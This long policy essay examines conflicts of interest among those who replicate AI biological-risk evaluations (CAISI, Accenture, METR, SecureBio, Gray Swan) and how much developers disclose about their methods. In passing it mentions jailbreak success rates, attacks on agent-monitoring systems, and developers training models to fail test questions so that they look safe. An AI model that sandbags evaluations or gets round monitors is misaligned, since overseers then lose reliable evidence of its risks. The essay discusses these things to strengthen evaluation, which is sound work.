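Officials were most one-sided in presenting the DeepSeek evaluation. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". The second phrase appeared in press articles such as the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). CAISI was more careful in its own text, where it acknowledged known limits in its measurements and said it was not declaring any model superior, as MeriTalk noted.

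With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Critics objected mainly to how NIST interpreted the findings. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare and pointed out that its report contained no evidence of malicious code or hidden backdoors in the models. Hartford has a stake too, since he releases open models. His objection also leaves out misuse, which can be easy even if a model contains no malicious code or backdoors.

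Later evaluations include several results favorable to Chinese models, which a propagandist would have left out. CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, ahead of GPT-5's 91.8%. In 2025, NIST announced that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. By the following spring, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests.

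When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro, it chose its benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly. This small replication is a good practice for any replicator. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old, while on CAISI's benchmarks it was level with one about eight months old.

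CAISI gave equal weight to five areas. V4 Pro was close to the leaders in science and mathematics but far behind in abstract reasoning and cybersecurity. CAISI fixed the tests in advance, so it could not pick them by their results, but other defensible weights would have produced a different gap.

Only one of these evaluations, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), addressed biological misuse directly. Testers asked several models a private set of sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored willingness and detail but did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result concerns safeguards rather than capability.

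CAISI also tested the models under different conditions. It accessed the American models through their usual online services, with the companies' filters on. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so any filters on Z.ai's service did not apply. CAISI disclosed this and warned that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results.

CAISI's set-up is realistic for an attacker who downloads the model, and may even understate the danger, because the attacker could also remove the refusal training. It may overstate the danger from an ordinary customer of Z.ai. The comparison would have been clearer if it had included both versions of GLM-5.2, and a rival company that left one out would have faced more suspicion than CAISI.

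CAISI was more careful when testing capability. It ran GLM-5.2 with Z.ai's recommended settings, reproduced two of Z.ai's results, and used a prompt that Z.ai supplied. Mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt. A tester who wanted the Chinese model to look weak could have left it out and still reported every answer accurately. Overall, CAISI's published methods look considerably fairer than the politics around them.

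Decisions about publication deserve more suspicion. The former State Department official writing in Just Security says CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. The joint report on Kimi K3 came out a week after the model's release, while the administration was debating how to respond to it. CAISI published the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments in July, after the reported stop on publication. If the stop still applied to American models, the public was learning much more about the risks of foreign models than about those of American ones.

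AISI's published work had the opposite imbalance, covering only American systems until 2026. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model it assessed separately. This focus could reflect sensible priorities, since American companies make most of the leading models. But it could still mislead readers who took the lack of negative findings about Chinese models as evidence that those models were safe.

A government can do little about having a national interest, but it can promise to publish on the same timetable and in the same detail whichever country a model comes from, and to explain any delay. Experts at a 2025 meeting on AI and biology suggested publishing general findings and sharing sensitive details with selected people through protected channels, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). An institute that does this should decide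 which details count as sensitive before it knows whether they embarrass anyone.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026, the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, a new laboratory supported by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The lab will use AI models to detect threats and develop countermeasures, while evaluating models will remain AISI's job.

The lab will have £100 million of public money. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits, plus access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research. The St Kitts Nevis Observer reports that the lab will be an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee.

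With credits counted at face value, the two companies could therefore provide up to £2 for every £1 of the public grant. Credits cannot pay salaries and probably cost the companies less than their face value, but the lab's scientists may come to rely on the models that the credits pay for.

If the government asked the lab to replicate Anthropic's biological evaluation of a new Claude model, the lab would be checking one of its main supporters and would have a reason to avoid embarrassing it. The lab might also worry that a "dangerous" verdict would lead to stricter filters on the model it was using to develop vaccines, although its special access might protect it from those. Replicating an evaluation of a model from xAI, which is not among the announced partners, would raise the opposite concern, because a harsh result would not harm the lab and might please its supporters.

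The same package gives AISI an extra £120 million from the government, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. Because this is public money, it does not make AISI financially dependent on the companies it tests. But AISI still needs access from those companies, and the ministers who fund it now have a prominent project that depends on OpenAI's and Anthropic's generosity.

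The lab could still help with a replication, because it will employ people who know both AI and biology. Its scientists could write harmless laboratory tasks, or check a model's answers without being told which company made the model. AISI's staff would need to set the scoring rule and decide the verdict themselves, and the published report should list the credits each company gave the lab.

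## Contractors and nonprofit evaluators as replicators

Consulting companies and nonprofits could also repeat a developer's biological risk evaluation. Most of them don't sell frontier models or have to please a government minister. But they need funding, and for most leading models only the developer can give them access.

An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason not to upset its client. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and could go to another agency if the first didn't give the top rating. Securities backed by risky mortgages ended up with top ratings. A developer that picks its own replicator could similarly hire whichever team usually finds the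 least capability in a model, without asking anyone to change a score.

An evaluator's other business with a developer can create a larger conflict of interest than the testing fee. Suppose a hypothetical evaluator earns $5 million a year from testing a developer's models and $100 million from other business with that developer. If a harsh report puts 10% of each at risk, the evaluator could lose $0.5 million in testing fees and $10 million in other business. Paying the fee through a neutral fund would protect only the testing income.

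Staff at these organizations can have their own conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that some skilled assessors may come from AI companies and hold shares that they usually cannot sell for some time. Others may hope for a job at the company they are assessing. In a replication, an assessor has a financial reason to be lenient if they hold shares in the model's developer, or harsh if they hold shares in a competitor.

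An evaluator that takes no money from developers still depends on them for access, as government institutes do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as depending on access arrangements as well as on the evaluator, and recommends multi-year written access terms. Under such terms, a developer could not punish an evaluator for one unfavorable report by withholding the next model.

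An evaluator that works for several competing developers depends less on each of them. It also learns confidential methods from all of them, and it may be slow to criticise one client's method if it recommended that method to another.

### Paying pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment with pollution auditors gives the most direct evidence that payment arrangements change what auditors report. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment, run with the state's environmental regulator, that changed this for a randomly chosen group of plants. Auditors were assigned to these plants at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors then repeated some of the measurements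 (back-checking). Auditors working under these rules were much less likely to report falsely that a plant was within pollution limits, and the plants cut their pollution.

The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of each. Central payment would be the easiest change to copy for AI. A fund could pay the same fee whatever the replicator found, and the developer would have no say in the amount.

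Random assignment would work less well here than in Gujarat, which had many plants and auditors, because only a few teams can run a serious biological evaluation. With four qualified teams and five developers, each team would expect to be assigned the same developer again soon, and could still want to stay on good terms with it.

Back-checks suit question sets, since a second team could rerun a random selection of the questions with the replicator's saved prompts and settings, then try to get better answers with its own prompts and settings. For an uplift study, recruiting new participants just to check the replicator would be too expensive, but a second team could rescore some of the samples and, as in the re-analysis of Active Site's trial, reread some of the conversations.

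A pollution reading is easier to check than a judgement about biological risk. Two instruments on the same chimney should give nearly the same number, whereas two competent teams can disagree about whether a model's advice would have helped a novice. The plants also had a regulator to fear once the reports became accurate. AI developers mostly have no such regulator, and the Belfer Center's review found no specific public response to most of the significant risks that outside evaluators had reported. Making evaluators more honest would improve the evidence but might not change what developers do.

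### Accenture inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic hired Accenture, a consulting company with a large stake in Anthropic's success. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, which Anthropic published on 18 September, announced that Accenture would place embedded evaluators at Anthropic. These are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards.

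Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. This is not a fee, and the companies have not published a price for any single evaluation. Spread evenly, $1 billion is $200 million a year for each company, about 13 times CAISI's current budget. One company's share would pay for more than 500 trials on the scale of Active Site's, so lack of money does not have to prevent a biological replication.

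Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly. In the same announcement, it conceded that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported. Until then, it plans to use different evaluators under different funding arrangements, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. If a paid and an unpaid evaluator ran the same test on the same model, a consistent gap between their results would suggest that payment mattered.

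Accenture's wider business with Anthropic is probably a bigger problem than the direct payment. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, with a practice dedicated to Claude and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A finding that a new Claude model was dangerous, or needed filters that interfered with ordinary work, could hurt a product that Accenture both sells and relies on.

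The same business would give Accenture a reason to make OpenAI's model look unsafe if it replicated a test of that model, since customers who lost confidence in the model might choose Claude. Accenture could easily end up doing such a replication. Its agreement with Anthropic is not exclusive, and Anthropic expects it to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. If Accenture built equally large practices around several companies' models, it would have less reason to favour any one of them, but it would have a reason to make all of them look safe.

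One argument for Accenture is that it is a very large company with many other clients. It could survive losing Anthropic more easily than a small specialist could, and a scandal over a false report would damage its reputation with all those other clients. Arthur Andersen had similar reasons to be careful, but Koivula and Tlaie note that it earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud.

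On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and no payment or other reward should depend on its findings. Nothing published suggests that Anthropic controls Accenture or makes its payment depend on what it finds, but Accenture clearly fails the condition against other significant business. The researchers did not object to direct payment itself, so a contractor whose only income from AI companies was a fixed testing fee could have met the conditions.

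### What has changed since September

In its next announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic said it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, an evaluator it does not pay. It also listed expectations for evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. A consulting company with a practice built around Claude does not fit these expectations well.

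CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic described its other partnerships, including those with Faculty and SecureBio, as early-stage, with less access and weaker rights to publish.

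Anthropic is sorting evaluators into three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require them to make redactions, but they can challenge the redactions publicly. METR is at the top level, with similar publication rights and much deeper access.

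SecureBio, the evaluator with the most relevant biology expertise, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. Anthropic will know SecureBio's verdict when it makes that decision, though nobody has said that the decision depends on it. It would be better to settle the terms of the next review before SecureBio delivers this one.

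The review also checks Anthropic's reasoning and evidence but does not repeat its tests. METR's staff inside Anthropic could see how the company ran a biological evaluation, but most of METR's published work there concerns sabotage, monitoring and automated research. Neither arrangement is yet a replication of a biological evaluation. A good replication would probably need both SecureBio's knowledge of biology and METR's access.

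### METR and its donors

METR states on its website that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. It also told journalists that it takes no money from AI companies' executives. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given it free model access and tokens, the units companies use to measure model usage. The tokens are a benefit, but METR would have little use for most of them if it stopped testing the companies' models.

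David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. In September 2026 the Substack author Kevin Bass alleged that two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, support METR and are partly funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic. Protos reported this in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* but said it had not checked the claim.

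According to Forbes reports cited by Protos, Moskovitz and his wife moved an Anthropic stake of at most 0.8% of the company into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. A 0.8% stake would be worth more than $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz has said that the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. A commenter quoted by Protos also noted that Coefficient Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei, the sister of co-founder Dario Amodei.

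If the allegation is right, a lenient report could benefit METR only by raising Anthropic's value and so enriching a foundation, which might then give METR more money. That is a much weaker incentive than Accenture's, since Anthropic can decide whether to renew Accenture's contract. METR also does not appear to be short of money, having announced $71 million of new commitments over six months. Donors who worry about AI might even prefer alarming findings.

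METR's conduct gives some further reassurance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that during a pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. When METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach, they could not query the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. These limits on access probably affected the investigation more than any donor did.

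METR is also among the assessors that OpenAI named in November, so it works closely with two direct competitors. If it replicated a test of an OpenAI model, the alleged tie to Anthropic would give it a reason to judge the model harshly, and readers would need to know about the tie even though neither company had given METR money. METR could address this by publishing with each report what it can learn about its largest donors' holdings in AI companies.

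### SecureBio's rules

SecureBio has published unusually specific rules for itself. It asks for-profit companies to cover its costs for some work and accepts no payment from them for the rest, and it discloses which arrangement applied in every public report. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it gives no AI developer organisational or financial control over its research.

SecureBio also keeps control of its methods, analysis and public reports. Developers see a report before publication to point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove results for being unfavourable. SecureBio itself redacts dangerous biological information, either using an existing list of content that models should refuse to provide or after consulting people from universities, government and civil society. It states whether any redactions materially affect the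 conclusions.

Approval rights like those Anthropic has at its lowest level are hard to reconcile with these rules. SecureBio has not necessarily broken them, because it wrote them for assessments of models, and reviewing a chapter of a risk report may be different work. But a reader who had seen only SecureBio's page could assume that Anthropic could not block publication.

SecureBio's rules on questions are especially useful for a replication. It keeps some questions private, as a holdout set, and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on questions that others have seen. If a model scored 80% on the shared questions and 60% on equally difficult holdout questions, the developer might have trained it on the shared ones, deliberately or by accident. SecureBio also puts distinctive strings of text into its test files to detect leaks. When it runs private tests for a developer,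 it withholds the answers and reports only overall scores, which makes it harder to train a model to pass.

These precautions could reveal that a developer's original result was too favorable. They also make SecureBio's own work difficult to check, because only SecureBio has the questions. An institute such as AISI could hold a sealed copy and run a sample of the questions, though every extra copy makes a leak more likely.

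Strict replication would limit SecureBio's freedom to choose its methods, because it would have to follow the developer's choices even where it thinks they are poor. It could follow the developer's method first, then run its own tests and report the two sets of results separately.

SecureBio has no rival model to promote, but it works to reduce biological risk. Evidence that AI models pose little biological risk could make some of that work seem less urgent to donors. This stake is modest compared with Accenture's, and almost every biosecurity specialist shares it.

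### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes results for many developers side by side in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 78 models and 17 tests. The biological test, which has results for 54 models, measures how often a single attack attempt gets past a model's safeguards, not how capable the model is. In November 2026 the rate was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

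Gray Swan promises to test every new release and publish all the results, which leaves it less room to single out particular companies. It also runs public competitions in which people attack models without knowing which company made them. More than 4,500 people took part in the November round. A replicator could do the same for biology by giving experts answers from several models with the models' names removed.

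The tracker may have a commercial conflict of interest. An entry from 2 December lists results for an Nvidia model under the label "Gray Swan Cygnet", apparently a version with Gray Swan's own protections. Because Gray Swan sells protections, it gains when unprotected models look weak, whoever makes them. It sensibly keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but customers therefore cannot easily check whether the questions favor its product.

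The table shows which results each evaluator's interests probably favor. The entries are inferences about incentives, not evidence that any evaluator has skewed a result.

| Evaluator | Main stake | Testing Anthropic | Testing Anthropic's competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Sells services built on Claude and receives Anthropic's fees | Towards leniency | Towards harshness, unless they are clients too |
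| METR | Needs access; alleged link between its donors and Anthropic shares | Weakly towards leniency | Unclear |
| SecureBio | Needs access; works to reduce biological risk | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gray Swan | Apparently has its own protections to promote | Towards harshness about safeguards | Towards harshness about safeguards |

### AEF-1 and stricter proposals

SecureBio's rules build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an evaluators' association that includes SecureBio. As SecureBio applies it, the standard requires evaluators to seek enough access and disclose what they got, minimise and disclose conflicts of interest, control their own analysis, describe their methods, and protect sensitive information. SecureBio follows AEF-1 and lets some developers cover its costs, so the standard evidently allows evaluators to take payment from the company they are testing. Because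 evaluators, including SecureBio, wrote the standard for themselves, it is a useful promise but a weak form of enforcement.

Kalkar and colleagues endorse guidance that individuals should stay out of an evaluation if they or their immediate family directly hold shares in the company under test. A SecureBio or METR employee with Anthropic shares could follow that rule and still replicate OpenAI's evaluation, where a harsh result might raise the value of those shares. For a replication, the rule should also cover shares in any competing developer. The open letter's condition on commercial business is broader, since it covers frontier AI companies in general.

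*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. A nonprofit body would accredit auditors and could withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in demand for audits, although the proposals would also restrict their own organisations.

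Charnock, Williams and colleagues want embedded evaluators and the company to agree on access, independence and legal protection before work begins. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body. Their paper is mainly about how companies use AI internally, but similar terms would also suit a biological replication. An evaluator who had agreed on access in advance would have less reason to fear losing it over an unwelcome interim result.

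Kalkar and colleagues propose a stricter financial rule that would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They compare it to the US law that limits the other services financial auditors can sell to their clients. The ban would address Accenture's conflict more directly than any change in who pays the testing fee. It would presumably also have to cover services built on Claude, because selling those depends on the model's reputation just as much as selling advice to Anthropic does.

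Lawmakers have begun to recognise independent verification organisations, which are licensed bodies that check AI systems against set requirements. Kalkar and colleagues describe the American legislation so far. A California law passed in September 2026 lets evaluators earn an official designation by showing expertise and independence, but developers do not have to use them. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The federal FRONTIER AI Act, still a bill, would require an assessment by a licensed organisation every six months. An assessor could meet all these requirements by checking a developer's documents, so none guarantees that anyone will repeat a biological test.

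### Pooled payment and rotation

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They estimate that 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would come to about $10 million to $50 million per company. The smallest of those contributions would cover five trials on the scale of Active Site's.

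It matters who controls the fund. Koivula and Tlaie would have the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the initial money, but the Forum represents the companies. Kalkar and colleagues would bar both the companies and the evaluators from governing the fund, and would separate the body that licenses evaluators from the one that assigns and pays them. They want a law to make contributions compulsory, because companies could stop paying into a voluntary fund after a bad year.

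The US Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Separate committees oversee the research and review the results independently of the sponsors. Active Site's trial also had mixed funding, but it lacked that separation between funders and reviewers. A replication fund could adopt the institute's committee structure without new legislation.

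Even a well-run fund would leave some conflicts. Its money would come from companies that all gain if current AI models in general look safe. A team paid by the fund would still need access from the developer, and the team's parent company might still sell the developer's products.

Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating assessors after a set period so that none of them becomes too attached to one company. In biology, a new team needs time to learn how to get the best out of a model, so it might underestimate the danger in its first round. But rotation could also produce replications with little extra work if each incoming team had to repeat one of its predecessor's tests. The outgoing team would then know that its successor would check its work, much as Gujarat's auditors knew about the back-checks.

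### If the rules exclude too many people

One objection to strict rules is that they would leave few qualified people. Someone who understands both frontier models and practical biology may well have worked for a developer, received funding from one, or hoped to do so. Kalkar and colleagues add that no criteria or institutions yet exist for accrediting AI evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow rapidly without loss of quality, which will be hard if every past connection disqualifies a candidate.

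The objection is stronger for replications than for ordinary audits. If only ties to Google counted, a former Anthropic employee could audit Google without an obvious problem. In a comparison between competitors, though, a tie to any of them can matter. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 people could lead a biological replication and that three developers each have ties to a different 8 of them. Excluding people only from tests of the company they are tied to would leave 32 people to test each developer. Excluding everyone with a tie to any of the three would leave 16 to do all of the work.

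That is a reason to distinguish between ties that people can end and those they cannot. A consulting company can choose between selling Claude and evaluating it, and most people can sell listed shares or decline a bonus, so it is reasonable to require these things. Nobody can undo a previous job, so disclosure and a waiting period make more sense than a permanent ban. Someone who cannot yet sell their shares could help with elicitation and leave the scoring to others.

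Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors form consortia when no single organisation has enough expertise. Kalkar and colleagues would accept this as long as one lead organisation remained accountable. In a replication, SecureBio could provide the questions and biological judgement, and METR could check that the developer had supplied the right version of its model. Accenture could supply staff and computing without seeing the scores. A team with no significant business with any of the developers should sign the verdict.

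## Sharing elicitation methods and safeguards with a competitor

Any team repeating a biological risk evaluation, whether a competitor or a group with no stake in the result, needs to know how the model's developer ran the original. A competitor could also use that information to improve its own models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological question sets and notes that outsiders need many of the same details to reproduce a score.

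| Detail | Why the replicator needs it | What a competitor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and active safeguards | Versions differ in ability and in how often they refuse | Study what the model can do without its filters |
| Prompts | Different wording can produce a different score | Copy them, or learn how the developer got round refusals |
| Tools and surrounding software | Search, calculators and multi-step routines can raise scores | Build the same things into its own products |
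| Settings, such as the number of attempts | More attempts give more chances of a right answer | Estimate how much computing the developer spends |
| Questions | Different questions make a different test | Train its own model on them |
| Scoring rules and grader | Two graders may mark the same answer differently | Learn the right answers, some of them hazardous |

A replicator needs the same version without safeguards that the developer tested, because another such version may be less capable. In OpenAI's report on its o1 model, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them on two chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that training a model to stop refusing may make it less capable.

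Prompts and tools can be valuable trade secrets. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which single techniques, such as training a model to use tools or prompting it to reason step by step, raised its scores enough to rival those of significantly larger models. A competitor that learned such a technique could get similar gains without paying for the training they would otherwise require. Some developers also give a model extra training for the test, and describing this fully would mean disclosing the training data.

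A developer that had to bypass its own safeguards to run the test has, in effect, a list of their weaknesses. Attackers could use that list if it leaked, and a competitor could use it to win customers.

Test questions could end up in the competitor's training data by accident, which would probably raise its model's score on later tests. A competitor that wanted its model to look safe could instead train it to fail those questions while leaving the rest of its knowledge intact. SecureBio's holdout questions would help expose either problem.

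Scoring rules often contain the right answers, so they may be the most hazardous part of the package. The replicator can't simply substitute its own rules. Researchers have found that AI graders recognise answers from their own family of models and mark them more generously, so a competitor that used its own model as the grader would change the test.

### What developers disclose now

STREAM has 28 criteria, which cover the threat a test relates to, how the developer built and scored the test, elicitation, results, comparison scores and interpretation. A report gets full, half or no credit on each criterion. Developers can leave out sensitive details without losing credit if they show those details to an independent party that vouches for them in the report. STREAM's authors, who include staff of METR, SecureBio and GovAI, consulted 23 experts, some of them at AI companies.

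The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a bad test with a thorough description would rate well under it. McCaslin and colleagues also concede that even a highly detailed report may not allow replication, because the model version, the software or the questions may be private.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM, a standard all three had helped to write, to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had published these reports before STREAM existed, so a low mark does not mean that a company ignored the standard.

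At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison partly or fully, but individual tests generally met far fewer. One OpenAI test met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and another met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. For example, Anthropic reported a score on 33 private questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. The missing elicitation details would be the biggest problem for a replicator. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold these details because they could help attackers or are commercially valuable.

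Neither reason explains every gap, since each company left out something that a competitor was willing to publish. All three used versions of SecureBio's virology test, but only OpenAI and Anthropic published the human experts' scores for comparison, and only Google DeepMind published confidence intervals.

Ho and Berg reached a similar view in their review for the research group Epoch AI. Four of the eight developers they examined (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no information about whether they had run biological risk evaluations. Anthropic had published the most, with ten evaluations of Claude Opus 4, but the reviewers could not work out one of the scales. Anthropic had set a threshold of five times a baseline score of 25%, or 125%, without saying whether a score could exceed 100%. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy protects the public, but they think this reason is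 "unlikely to be the full story" when developers omit details as harmless as the range of a scale.

Both reviews cover models from 2025 or earlier, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for 2026 reports. The nearest update is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. It ranks Anthropic first overall and OpenAI first for risk assessment, because OpenAI had a broader set of evaluations and more varied outside testing. It gives failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, three of the four developers that Ho and Berg had found silent. The index grades safety practices in general, so a good grade does not mean that a competitor could repeat a company's biological tests.

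*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format that would fill some of the remaining gaps. Developers would state whether they had tested earlier versions of a model without reporting the results, and what legal or strategic constraints had limited publication. Promises to tell governments more than the public don't necessarily help, since the developer may still choose what to disclose. Stelling and colleagues describe a framework in which the developer aims to share information with authorities once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, but decides what information to share.

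### When silence need not mean bad results

Economists have an argument for assuming the worst of a company that says nothing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with a seller of boxed apples who may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller says a box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to reveal the true number.

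By the same reasoning, a developer's refusal to describe its elicitation would show that it was done badly, but only under conditions that seldom hold for biological evaluations. First, buyers must be able to check the seller's claim at no cost. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's claim to have elicited a model thoroughly is closer to the doctor's. Second, buyers must know that the seller has the information being withheld, and a developer that publishes nothing may never have run the test.

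Above all, disclosure has to cost the company nothing. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, a 1986 paper, defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure lowers the present value of a company's cash flows. A prompt that helps a competitor's model catch up fits that definition well. In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed that when disclosure has a fixed cost, the higher the cost, the better the news must be before a company will reveal it. Richardson (2001) summarises this result in *Discretionary Disclosure*.

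An example with invented numbers shows how much the loss from disclosure matters. Suppose developers' methods are worth anything from 0 to 100 points in public trust, with every value equally likely. A developer that publishes its methods gets their true value minus that loss. A silent developer gets the average value for all silent developers, because readers cannot tell them apart.

If disclosure sets a developer back 20 points, one with methods worth 40 is left with 20 after publishing. The silent developers, with methods worth between 0 and 40, also average 20, so 40 is the break-even point. Readers should think less of a silent developer but should not assume its methods are worthless. If the loss is 50 points, even the best developer gains nothing by publishing, so everyone stays silent and readers can't learn anything about a developer's methods from its silence.

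Now suppose the developer can show its methods to a neutral party that won't pass them on, and loses only 5 points by doing so. The break-even point falls to 10, so a developer that still refuses probably has methods worth about 5. Refusing a trustworthy neutral party is therefore much stronger evidence of a bad evaluation than refusing a competitor, which is weak evidence.

The cost of disclosure can also fall over time, as Christina Zhu notes in teaching slides on Verrecchia's model. Prompts written for a retired model are probably worth less to a competitor than those for the developer's newest model, so a developer could promise to release them on a fixed date. This would not suit hazardous answers, or questions the developer wants to reuse.

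Richardson also reports Verrecchia's later result that companies reveal more when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts them more. A developer that hides its score on a test with hundreds of questions should therefore arouse more suspicion than one that doesn't disclose a few inconclusive red-teaming sessions.

All of this assumes that readers know how serious the drawbacks of disclosure are, which they seldom do. A developer with something to hide can exaggerate them, so readers need other ways to judge whether its reasons for withholding information are sincere.

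### Signs of convenient secrecy

A developer can legitimately withhold details of its elicitation methods and safeguards when they would help an attacker or give a competitor something valuable, as long as it withholds no more than necessary. But secrecy is convenient for the developer when it mainly stops others from finding a mistake. Both motives can be behind the same refusal, and the developer may not know which is stronger.

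The best way to judge a developer's reason for refusing to share is to see how it responds to a neutral party that has passed security checks, has no competing model and has promised not to share what it sees. Fear of helping a competitor justifies refusing OpenAI or Anthropic, but hardly justifies refusing the UK AI Security Institute. A single refusal still proves little, because evaluators who work for several AI companies could carry know-how from one to another without meaning to, as Charnock and colleagues warn in their paper on outside access. A developer with that worry could suggest a different evaluator, or let the first one read the files on the developer's premises without taking copies. If it rejects every candidate and every arrangement, the worry is probably an excuse.

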